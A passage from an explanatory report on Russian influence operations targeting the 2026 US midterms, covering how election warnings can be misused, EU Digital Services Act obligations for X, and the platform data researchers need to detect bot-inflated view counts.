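*Officials see gaps in election communications as AI makes foreign influence easier* (DiMolfetta, 2026) cited sources who said that cooperation between the federal government and its partners in the states and industry was weakening by October 2026. Congress's access may have improved. A week later, *Russia targets Democrats and Ukraine supporters ahead of midterms* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported that Warner and Himes were getting better access under the new intelligence director, Jay Clayton. But classified briefings for Congress don't help county election officials decide what to tell voters about a video.

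An official warning can also be misused. Warner and Himes feared that President Trump would cite foreign interference to reject a defeat, and CBS News' *Top intel Democrats say they've "war-gamed" how to react* (2026) describes their preparations. According to Matishak, the scenarios included Trump seizing on an isolated or fabricated piece of intelligence. Warner and Himes asked Clayton and the CIA director, John Ratcliffe, to be available on election day so that, if no briefing had supported such a claim, Himes could at least say so on television.

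This is a reason to make warnings specific, not to avoid them. A useful warning would identify the videos, give the agencies' confidence in the attribution, estimate the real audience and make clear that fake videos on X don't alter ballots. It would also help to decide before the campaign who may issue a warning and on what grounds. In Canada, a panel of senior civil servants decides whether to warn the public during federal elections, which makes it harder for a governing party to publicise only the interference that hurts it.

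### What EU law requires of X

The EU's Digital Services Act requires very large platforms, including X, to assess and reduce "systemic risks" to elections and public debate. The law mentions manipulation through fake accounts and automation, so it covers inflated view counts. A platform that breaks the law can be fined up to 6 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover.

The DSA doesn't make false statements illegal. Whether a platform must act on a report of illegal content depends on other EU or national laws, so it matters which law the report cites. Nazari and Smirnova argued that the Swedish fakes broke Sweden's criminal law on defamation and, by using news organisations' logos, its trademark law. A broadcaster that owns a copied logo can make the trademark complaint directly, which may be easier for X to assess than a researcher's report about an influence operation. CheckFirst encourages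 people and organisations to file formal complaints when someone impersonates them.

The European Commission opened proceedings against X in December 2023. Two years later it fined the company €120 million for the deceptive design of its blue checkmarks, an inadequate ad archive, and obstacles to researchers' access to public data. The fine didn't cover X's handling of illegal content and information manipulation, which the Commission was still investigating. In August 2026 Nazari and Smirnova still described X's response to Matryoshka as a "potential" failure to reduce systemic risk, and they sent the Commission their evidence.

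The law has a limited direct effect on the midterm campaign because it protects people in the EU, and the clips targeted Americans. But if the Commission made X detect Matryoshka's bots more quickly in Europe, X would have little technical reason to leave the same bots active in the United States.

### The data researchers need

Researchers have lost much of the access they had when X was still Twitter. In 2023 the company ended free access to its API, and collecting large amounts of data became too expensive for many universities and volunteer groups. The company also used to publish data from the influence operations it removed, including the six fake networks of 2022 that DiResta discussed. Its announcement about the 13,000 accounts gave a total but no breakdown by country. Outsiders need the posts and account IDs to check whether any of those accounts belonged to Matryoshka.

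Even with good access to public posts, investigators can't always identify who runs the accounts. Arab News' *'Sleeper agent' bots on X fuel US election misinformation, study says* describes a 2024 investigation by the American Sunlight Project, which couldn't determine who ran a set of pro-Russian accounts. The most useful evidence of false views is X's records of which accounts loaded each post.

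X wouldn't have to publish those records in full, because doing so would reveal what ordinary people had been reading. For each public post with more than, say, 10,000 views, it could release the views per hour, the number of different accounts that viewed the post and the share of views from accounts it later suspended. If only 1,000 accounts had produced 200,000 views, nobody would need to argue about engagement ratios. An archive of suspended accounts' posts would help researchers see whether the bots worked only for Matryoshka or for many customers.

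X already publishes data of this kind about Community Notes. A public comment submitted to the Oversight Board (2025), which reviews Meta's moderation decisions, praised X for releasing the notes, the ratings and the algorithm that decides which notes to show. DiResta used this data to examine why no correction had appeared under the Los Angeles rumour, but nobody outside X can examine a view count in the same way.

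The DSA may offer a way to obtain the missing records. Since October 2025, researchers approved by a national regulator can request unpublished platform data if they need it to study systemic risks in the EU. A project about the American midterms alone wouldn't qualify, but one about Matryoshka's campaigns in Sweden and Germany could. If the same bots loaded the American clips, a European study could also help identify who supplied the false views before the midterms.
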